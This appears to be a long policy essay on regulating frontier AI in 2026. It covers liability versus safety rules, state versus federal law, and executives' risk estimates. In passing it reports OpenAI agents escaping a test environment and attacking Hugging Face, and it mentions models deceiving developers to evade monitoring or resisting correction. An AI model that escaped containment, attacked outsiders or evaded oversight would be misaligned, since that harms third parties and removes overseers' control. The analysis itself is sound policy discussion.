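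Huang explained his reasoning eight days later to Ezra Klein of the New York Times. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he saw two engineering problems in the attack on Hugging Face. One was containment, since testers have to isolate agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant forbidding an agent to use certain means to finish its task. He said that a company that ships an unsafe product already faces civil and possibly criminal liability. His advice about existing law, quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026), was to "apply it."

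Klein brought up a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees said that intense competition kept each company from slowing down alone. Huang disagreed, saying that these are "companies with agency" and that any of them can decide not to launch. If a lab had no way to contain its experiments, it would have to be shut down. A shutdown would be harsher than anything Amodei has proposed, and no existing statute clearly gives anyone the power to order one before harm occurs.

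Huang's opposition to new law has exceptions besides the product rules he favors. In June he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). In the September interview he supported outside safety auditors.

Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", so labs have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned. He gave Meta's delay of Muse as an example and cited the threat of lawsuits as another incentive. In late September he said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", The Express Tribune reported.

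### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Huang also told Klein that it made no sense to ask for regulation while asking for exemptions from antitrust or product liability law.

These two exemptions would do very different things. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That waiver would not affect product liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials have said that AI companies also sought relief from liability, but the officials didn't name them (凤凰网). If any company did, Huang was right to object, because it was trying to remove the deterrent that he and Zuckerberg rely on.

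The antitrust problem is real. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying users across the country. They claimed that the chief executives' public replies to the essay helped form an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

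They may not get the exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on common safety standards.

An article in Lawfare suggests a smaller fix. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. This would help labs share research, but it would probably not protect an agreement to slow down, and official guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

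Under existing law, labs that agree to slow down together may be taken to court. A government safety rule avoids this problem because the labs don't have to agree on anything. Anyone who opposes a legal waiver for such agreements because companies shouldn't make them in private has a good reason to prefer a binding rule.

### Where customers and courts do work

Huang comes from an industry in which companies lose money when they make mistakes. He said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design. A chip company can't easily repair a faulty circuit after selling the chip, and the wrong answers go to the customer who paid for it. When a mathematician found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, Intel eventually replaced chips at a cost of $475 million.

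Many faults in AI products are like this. If an agent deletes a company's files, the company notices, switches to a competitor and perhaps sues, and the developer can afford to pay. Meta's delay of Muse is another example, since few people would trust a shopping agent that misused their money. Developers already have a reason to prevent such faults without a new law, though one might still help.

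But Huang also said most labs now put 80 percent of their effort into capability. He expects the balance to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If he is right about the current split, the market has not yet produced the care he considers normal, even after several years of selling AI to hundreds of millions of people. Karpf (2026) suggests in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this is because the companies are racing for market share and investors' money, and that regulation is one way to change what a market rewards.

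Customers also punish only some kinds of misalignment. An agent that helps its user break into a bank is aligned with that user, and the bank can't protect itself by switching to another vendor because it never bought the agent.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to young people. The states alleged that Meta had designed the platforms to be addictive. If they were right, the commercial incentive made the product worse, because harmed users kept coming back. The settlement shows that existing law can be expensive for a large company, but it came almost three years after the states sued, and they sued over harm that had already happened.

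### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general problem four decades ago. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether society should rely on lawsuits or on safety rules:

| Consideration | What it favors | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if companies know more than officials | Developers know their own models best, but nobody knows the chance of catastrophe |
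| Whether the company can pay for the harm | Regulation, if it can't | A large developer can pay for ordinary faults but not for a global disaster |
| Whether victims would actually sue | Regulation, if many wouldn't | Victims may not be able to trace an engineered virus to a model |
| Administrative cost | Liability, since courts act only after harm | The cost of a testing law is tiny next to a catastrophe |

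Huang and Zuckerberg have a point about knowledge and administrative cost, but for a catastrophe, a company's ability to pay for the harm matters most. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, somewhat less than a year of the world's output. The expected harm is $10 trillion. But a court can't take more than the company has, so the company can expect to pay at most 10 percent of $1 trillion, or $100 billion, and everyone else bears the other 99 percent of the expected harm.

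Suppose a precaution would halve the risk at a cost of $200 billion, mostly from delayed products. Society would avoid $5 trillion in expected harm, 25 times the cost. The company would save only $50 billion in expected damages, so its shareholders would lose money by paying for the precaution. If a court were only 50% likely to hold the company responsible, the saving would fall to $25 billion.

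The cap makes no difference to smaller accidents:

| Harm if it happens | Expected harm at 10% | Most the company expects to pay | Share it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 1% |

After an extinction the share would be zero, which was also the weakness of Anthropic's 2024 proposal to rely on liability.

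The company would pay for the same 1 percent of a $100 trillion disaster however unlikely the disaster is, but the expected harm it doesn't pay for depends heavily on the probability. At 10 percent, that gap is $9.9 trillion, or about $1,200 for every person alive. At one in 100,000, it is $990 million, or 12 cents a person, and an expensive law to close it would be a waste.

Executives don't want to die either, so they have a reason to be careful even without a court to enforce it. That reason is weaker when several companies are racing. If the total risk is 10 percent and rivals would cause eight of those percentage points anyway, an executive who holds back lowers his own chance of death by only two points, and his company falls behind.

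A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), concludes that it is generally best to use regulation alongside lawsuits rather than in place of them. Neither leads companies to take the right level of care on its own, because regulators don't know enough about each company's risk, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. With both, a rule can set a minimum for every company, and the threat of damages gives companies that know their own risk is unusually high a reason to do more.

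Since 1957, Congress has limited what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident, and operators also need a federal license to run a reactor. Few people would accept the limit on damages as a reason to abolish the licensing requirement.

### Do smaller failures discipline the labs?

The best reply to Shavell is that smaller failures may be frequent and expensive enough to make a company careful, even if it doesn't fear a lawsuit over a catastrophe. The same precautions may also prevent the large failures. If better containment costs a lab $10 billion and saves it $15 billion in losses from ordinary accidents, the lab will pay for it. If a catastrophe would also start with an escaped model, that containment protects the public at no extra cost.

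The incidents of 2026 are the best available test of this reply. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents carried out some 17,600 attack actions against Hugging Face, according to 财联社's *黄仁勋最新表态* (2026). Amodei says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Failures are clearly frequent, and they affect what companies do. OpenAI asked California for a stricter law in August, and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

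It is much less clear that the failures were costly. Amodei called the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal, so even a court award of full compensation would barely have affected OpenAI's finances. The agents had escaped from a test and attacked an outsider, so no customer had a faulty product to return. Much of the pressure on OpenAI seems to have come from publicity and fear of what a stronger swarm might do, neither of which depends on damages.

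Huang's advice to apply existing law would also be hard to follow here. American hacking law mostly punishes people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody had asked the agents to attack. Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI for negligence, but Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for $13 billion. Nvidia, which Huang controls and which sells chips to the AI industry, now decides whether to sue. This is a clear example of Shavell's worry that a company may never face a suit for the harm it does.

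Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The pause was responsible and supports Huang's view that labs can stop when they want to. But after two months of embarrassment, OpenAI had still not fixed its containment, which Huang regards as an ordinary engineering problem.

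Even if every lab learned from its accidents, that would prevent only the dangers that cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and 80 percent of that risk comes from faults that show up early in ordinary use. If companies fixed all of those faults, a 2 percent risk would remain, or 160 million expected deaths if catastrophe means that everyone dies. A developer would have no early accident to learn from if a model behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, or if the first sign that a model had helped a terrorist make a virus was the virus's release.

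Zuckerberg has named one danger of this sort himself. According to ABC News, he wrote that companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Customers can't see that race because it takes place inside the labs, and it may even give them better products for a while. Zuckerberg says Meta will hold back, but his argument gives competitors no reason to do the same.

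The claim that markets and existing law are enough fits a low estimate of catastrophic risk, because most of the expected harm then comes from ordinary faults, which customers and courts handle tolerably. Huang, who sees no chance that the world will end by 2030, can consistently make this claim. Someone who puts the risk at ten percent needs evidence that the causes of catastrophe appear first as ordinary product faults, and that labs correct them before their models become much stronger. The best evidence would be a complete record of incidents showing that they become rarer after companies respond to them. Companies have little reason to publish such a record voluntarily, so an executive who relies on this argument should at least support a law requiring them to report every serious incident.

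## Should only national governments make the rules?

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to report serious incidents. The last of the executives' seven reasons is that states shouldn't make such rules. Someone can hold this view and still want very strict rules, because it concerns which government makes them. Whether it fits a high estimate of the risk depends on whether the people who gave this reason also worked for a binding federal law.

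### OpenAI's two letters

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047. He supported the bill's aim but argued that national security and American competitiveness called for federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024). He also argued that federal agencies know the most about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that if states competed with them for scarce experts, none would have enough. He was content for states to deal with hiring bias, deepfakes and the building of data centers.

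Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. He said that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's logic, and Californians would have no protection for their data.

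Wiener was nearly right about the provisions. Kwon objected to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce rules about weapons of mass destruction, and he warned in general terms that the bill would slow innovation. But he didn't name any duty on developers that he wanted removed. If Congress had proposed the same text, most of his letter would not have applied.

The second letter came a year later, while California was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules once it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He said OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the federal testing center.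 In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety.

The European half of this request was reasonable. The code is a way to comply with the AI Act, which carries fines, although the European Commission couldn't impose them on these developers until August 2026. The federal half was much weaker, because a company could have satisfied a binding law by signing a voluntary agreement with the testing center, which it could break without penalty.

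SB 53 contains a better version of the same idea. California may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then violates it also violates state law.

### How far do the state laws conflict?

A patchwork is expensive if each state wants something different. So far, the three states with frontier safety laws want almost the same thing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their duties in detail:

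| Duty on the largest developers | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Pay for an outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Keep ownership details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty for a violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |

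These duties don't conflict. A developer that hires an auditor, files the ownership forms and always meets the shortest deadline complies with all three laws. The laws are similar partly because legislatures rejected stricter bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

Even a much worse patchwork of state laws would cost little compared with the value of avoiding a 10 percent risk of death. Suppose all fifty states passed a transparency law, each law cost each developer $5 million a year, and developers could not reuse work done for one state in another. Ten developers would spend $25 billion over ten years, or about $74 for each American. Avoiding a 10 percent risk of death is worth about $1 million to each American, so the fifty laws would be worth their cost if together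 they removed even 0.01 percent of that risk.

Spending more won't let a developer obey two state laws that contradict each other, though. One state might order it to publish a test result that another orders it to keep secret. Such conflicts become more dangerous as states claim more power. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California could halt a training run, nobody in Texas would get the model either. California has less than an eighth of the country's people, and people elsewhere can't vote out its legislators. That is a good argument for leaving the power to halt training to the federal government, but no state has that power now. It is a weak argument against state laws that make companies publish documents, and Congress can override a state law it dislikes.

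### What the federal government could do better

The better case for federal law is that the state laws are too weak. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives two examples in *Congress Should Do Something*. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits, but its law requires little of auditors beyond following "generally accepted auditing standards", and the developers choose and pay them. Bullock expects lenient audits as a result.

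A federal agency could write detailed standards, license auditors and revoke their licenses. It could also use classified information to test whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon, which no state could easily do. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is ten percent should care far more about these powers than about paperwork in three states. But this is a reason to add a federal law, not to remove the state laws first. An agency might also not use its powers. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would write the rules, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

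Nuclear regulation in the United States is a consistent version of the "federal only" position. States may not regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but a federal commission does, and it can refuse to license a reactor.

### The ten-year moratorium and its successors

In 2025 Congress considered limiting states' power to regulate AI without giving that power to anyone else. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI. Bullock describes what would have replaced those laws as "essentially nothing". Supporters in the Senate tried to save the measure by shortening it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

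A month earlier in the New York Times, Amodei had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports that he sympathized with concerns about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He expected AI to change the world fundamentally, perhaps within two years, so the moratorium could easily have outlasted the period in which rules would help. He instead proposed a federal standard requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for risks. Until Congress passed one, states could adopt narrow disclosure rules that the federal standard would later replace, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

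This proposal meets the replacement rule and leaves state laws in force until a federal one exists. OpenAI's position that spring did not meet the rule, because the company wanted preemption (federal law overriding state law) with only voluntary testing.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were looking for another chance. They considered the annual defense bill, but LawAI pointed out that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed. The attempt failed, and the White House then turned to an executive order against state AI laws. Before it came out, Drew, a reporter for The Information, wrote that the planned order suggested a federal law on what AI companies must disclose. The suggestion was not binding, but it was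 some progress because the moratorium had offered no replacement.

The order's legal force is also doubtful. A president can direct federal agencies, but overriding a state law generally takes an act of Congress or a power that Congress has delegated. In late November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting every federal attempt to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

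In June 2026 the White House and Congress also discussed limiting state AI laws in return for support for a bill on children's online safety, though Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that no text existed yet. A child-safety law may be worth having, but it wouldn't replace a law about engineered viruses or loss of control over AI.

### The Great American AI Act

The first serious offer of a federal replacement came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two representatives argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". The risks also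 cross national borders, but few people conclude from this that Congress should wait for a treaty.

The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as California does. Beyond that, federally licensed auditors would judge every six months whether each developer's precautions were adequate. The federal testing center would get $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Violations could cost $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

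The draft is stronger on audits than any state law, but it has two gaps that should bother someone with a high estimate of the risk. First, Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate and the developer did nothing. The second gap concerns one of the most useful warnings of a coming loss of control, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident leaves this out, although the state laws include it.

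People disagree about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock think the three frontier laws are the most likely to be overridden. The draft's text supports their view, because it counts a developer's safety checks before release as part of development. Bullock expects courts to go further and strike down any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model. That could include some rules on chatbots for children.

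He worries more about laws that don't exist yet. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and they might pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the danger becomes more obvious. The draft would prevent that. Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but that a version which replaced only the frontier safety laws would be a very reasonable compromise.

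Others rejected it outright. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats working on AI, said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (*STATEMENT*, 2026). A coalition of advocacy groups wrote in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that Congress could pass the good parts without preemption. That is possible in principle, but preemption is what industry gets in return for accepting federal duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress seldom overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that a deal is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one.

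### Who supported a binding federal law?

Kwon's 2024 letter named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened researchers' access to computing, and the third concerned AI education. None would have forced OpenAI to test a model or allowed anyone to fine the company. The letter also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which did require developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order five months later, whereas a California statute would have remained in force. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency, which would have been a strong federal rule, but Kwon didn't ask for one in the letter.

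By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position considerably. Its June 2026 blueprint asks Congress to require audits, incident reporting, security for model weights, and a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. Congress would preempt state laws only once this framework was in place, and only those covering the same risks. The evaluators could recommend changes but not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. Models could therefore go unevaluated if the agency were understaffed. Still, these duties are binding and in most respects stronger than the state laws they would replace.

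OpenAI also stopped treating state laws only as an obstacle. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the Obernolte-Trahan draft a "productive step forward" and urged states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts. He still wanted states to stay out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it no longer held the objection in its 2024 form.

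Anthropic set a stricter condition on 10 June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). Its framework defines "rigorous" as at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes in it. Even then, the framework would limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress takes over and have courts resolve any doubt in favor of the states. The Obernolte-Trahan draft doesn't meet this condition, and Anthropic's own leaked draft bill probably didn't either, because it set a high bar for blocking a model. In November Amodei moved back toward favoring state rules, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

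Some in the industry wanted uniform rules but objected to the duties that came with them. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" threatened trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reported. The White House, which had pressed hardest for preemption, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

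Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent can consistently say that Congress should make the rules, provided they actively support a federal law about as strong as the state law they oppose. They should also want the state law to stay in force until the federal one takes effect. Suppose state laws remove 2 percent of the risk, a federal law would remove 10 percent and replace them, and Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing it. If the state laws stay in force unless the federal law passes, the expected reduction is 3.6 percent. If opponents get rid of the state laws first, Congress's chance of acting has to rise above 36 percent to do better. The Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that the chance would fall, because companies would have less reason to accept a federal rule. Preempting state laws without replacing them makes sense only for someone who thinks those laws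 do no good, which is an objection to the rules themselves rather than to states making them.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees support for strict AI rules in the Congress that meets in January 2027, but notes that any bill has to survive the president's veto. Trump's term runs until January 2029. An executive who opposes state laws until then may be choosing two years without any new binding rule. Supporting a federal law now therefore has to include asking Trump to sign it.

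## Do the executives who oppose rules think the risk is high?

Few executives have both put the chance of catastrophe at ten percent or more and opposed a binding safety rule. Of the six best-known executives in this dispute, only Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures that high. Musk has mostly supported safety rules, and Amodei now asks for stricter ones than any state has passed. Most of the opposition comes from people who think the risk is low or have never put a number on it.

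| Person | Latest figure | What the figure covers | Binding safety rules opposed | Binding safety rules supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25%, June 2026 | Collapse of civilization, no period reported | SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024; a legal pause | Amended SB 1047 (weakly); the three state transparency laws; a power to halt training |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | 10 to 20%, 2025 | Annihilation of humanity, in five to ten years | None known | SB 1047; a six-month moratorium in 2023 |
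| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No current figure | – | SB 1047, through OpenAI; government approval before release, in 2025 | A licensing agency in 2023; federal regulation in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No figure | – | SB 1047, through Google | No specific bill known; backed the September 2026 call to slow down |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No known figure | – | SB 1047, through Meta | None known |
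| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0%, September 2026 | The end of the world by 2030 | New laws for AI in general | Rules for products that contain AI |

The figures can't be ranked against each other, because the outcomes and periods differ so much.

### Amodei's number and Amodei's policy

Amodei's estimate has hardly moved in three years. In July 2023 he guessed that AI would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", Fortune (2023) reported. In September 2025 an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, but repeated an earlier figure of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really, really well (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). Those add up to 100 percent and leave no room for outcomes in between, so he can't have divided up the possibilities very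 carefully. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that the chance of civilizational collapse was 10 to 25 percent, according to a summary of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

None of these figures is clearly an estimate of extinction risk. If extinction made up a fifth of his 25 percent, his estimate for it would be 5 percent, which is below the 10 percent line. That would still mean 400 million expected deaths, so falling below the line matters less for cheap rules than for very expensive ones.

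There are two reasons, both weak, to count Amodei among the executives who oppose binding safety rules. In July 2024 his company, Anthropic, declined to support SB 1047 as it stood, though within a month it came to favor an amended version. Amodei also currently rejects a legal pause on AI development, which would be a binding safety rule if a legislature passed it, but he asks for a strict alternative, a power to halt particular training runs.

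For a long time he also asked for little, which is different from opposing rules. In the summer of 2025 he told an interviewer, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", and gave as an example someone saying that he wanted to slow things down (Fortune (2025)). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still thought transparency legislation was the right place to start. About a year after the Fortune interview, he did want to slow things down.

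Going by the numbers he has given, a rising fear of catastrophe can't explain that change. His estimate was about as high in 2023, when he thought strict rules were premature, as in 2026, when he wanted them. He changed his mind about what a rule could achieve and how soon it would be needed. In the inequality, r rose while p stayed about the same. His change of position is consistent, and it shows that someone's p(doom) alone is not a reliable guide to the policies they support.

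### Musk, who mostly supported the rules

Musk has used the same range for different outcomes. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that there was some chance, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, that AI "goes bad". The following year Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and he answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years. Reilly quotes both remarks in the Spectator. AI could go bad in many ways short of annihilation, so careful estimates of the two should have differed. At his trial against OpenAI in April 2026, he testified that AI "could kill us all" (Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026)), but that warning doesn't give a new probability.

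Elon Musk backed SB 1047 two days before the State Assembly voted on it. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years (Fortune (2024)). The bill would have covered his company's largest models. In March 2023 he had also signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

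xAI has gone to court against two state AI laws, which looks like a mismatch. One is a Californian law that makes developers disclose what data they trained on. In its complaint of December 2025, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The other is Colorado's AI Act, which xAI challenged in April 2026 on grounds that included free speech and vagueness (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). That law is about discrimination, for instance when software helps decide whom to hire (Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026)).

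Neither law is a binding safety rule in the sense used here, because neither is meant to prevent mass death or loss of control. Someone can be very worried about extinction and still think both laws are bad. xAI made the same distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice but complained that other parts would hurt innovation.

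Musk's politics fit his estimate less well. He spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly to help elect Donald Trump. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report large training runs. Musk's spending may have done more to remove that requirement than any lobbyist's letter, but it doesn't amount to opposing the rule, because a donor doesn't endorse every line of a platform.

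### How Altman changed his position

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post, he argued that governments should regulate its development. In 2023 he told senators that if AI "goes wrong, it could go quite wrong" (Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*), and asked them to create a licensing agency. OpenAI then sent a letter opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman made his "disastrous" remark in 2025. His request for regulation in 2026 was therefore as much a return to his earlier position as a change of mind.

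He called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" around the new capabilities. At the end of July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. OpenAI had also helped word the employees' petition for an international way to slow AI down.

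After Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier" (Hindustan Times, *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, 2026). Musk, who was suing Altman at the start of the summer, also backed Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law with audits and incident reports in June, before the attack in July. The attack may explain why Altman wanted a slower pace, but it can't be the whole reason he accepted binding duties. By June three states had laws or were about to pass them, and the blueprint would have replaced these with a single federal law. That gave OpenAI a good commercial reason to accept regulation, whatever Altman thought about the risk of extinction.

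We can't tell whether Altman's estimate of the risk rose, because he gave no figure that would allow a comparison. As late as September 2026, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). That is a serious warning, but it is as consistent with an estimate of 2 percent as with one of 30 percent, so he belongs in neither group. OpenAI's letter is one of the most important cases for the test if he thought in 2024 that the risk was above 10 percent, but it needs much less explaining if he thought the risk was 1 percent.

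### Silence, and a zero that ends in 2030

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom), because a number would imply a precision nobody has, but he called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI officer, likewise said in August 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

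In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that they took the risk seriously, but not that they put it as high as 10 percent, since plenty of people would sign if they thought the risk was 1 percent.

Among executives who have not given a number, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, may come closest to meeting the test. Axios reported that in 2025 he said "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios because he believed humanity would rise to the occasion. It is unclear whether he thought that would involve laws, and Google had opposed SB 1047 the year before. If "pretty high" means ten percent or more, Pichai is a clearer case than Amodei.

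In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that Zuckerberg and Huang have largely dismissed critics who see an existential risk, and that Zuckerberg drafted the voluntary accord the technology chiefs accepted in September 2026. A low estimate of the risk would easily explain his position. But he has never given a probability, and since 2024 he has accepted that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, so his estimate is also unclear.

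Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He was rejecting predictions of a catastrophe by that year, so his answer covers only a little over four years and doesn't give his estimate of the longer-term risk. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent over the next fifty years, spread evenly, would put it at less than 1 percent for the period to the end of 2030, and might well round that to zero in a television interview.

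Huang almost certainly doesn't believe the 10 percent figure either, since he says that apocalyptic predictions have no basis in science. He and Musk disagree even about the short term, because Musk's 10 to 20 percent, spread evenly over ten years, comes to roughly 4 to 9 percent between September 2026 and the end of 2030.

His other remarks allow for more danger than his estimate of zero. In the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and said companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should" (Hong). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang didn't adopt the word "hoax" when Trump phoned him on stage and used it to describe the fears, and that he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. So he thinks a lab could lose control of its work, and that the lab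 itself should decide when that has happened.

Outside the six, people's stated risk estimates fit their positions on SB 1047 fairly well. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, supported the bill and in August 2026 put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun opposed it and considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These are only a few people, and their estimates and positions date from different years. Still, the fit is evidence against the common suspicion that people don't believe the estimates they give.

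### Why a number and a position might not match

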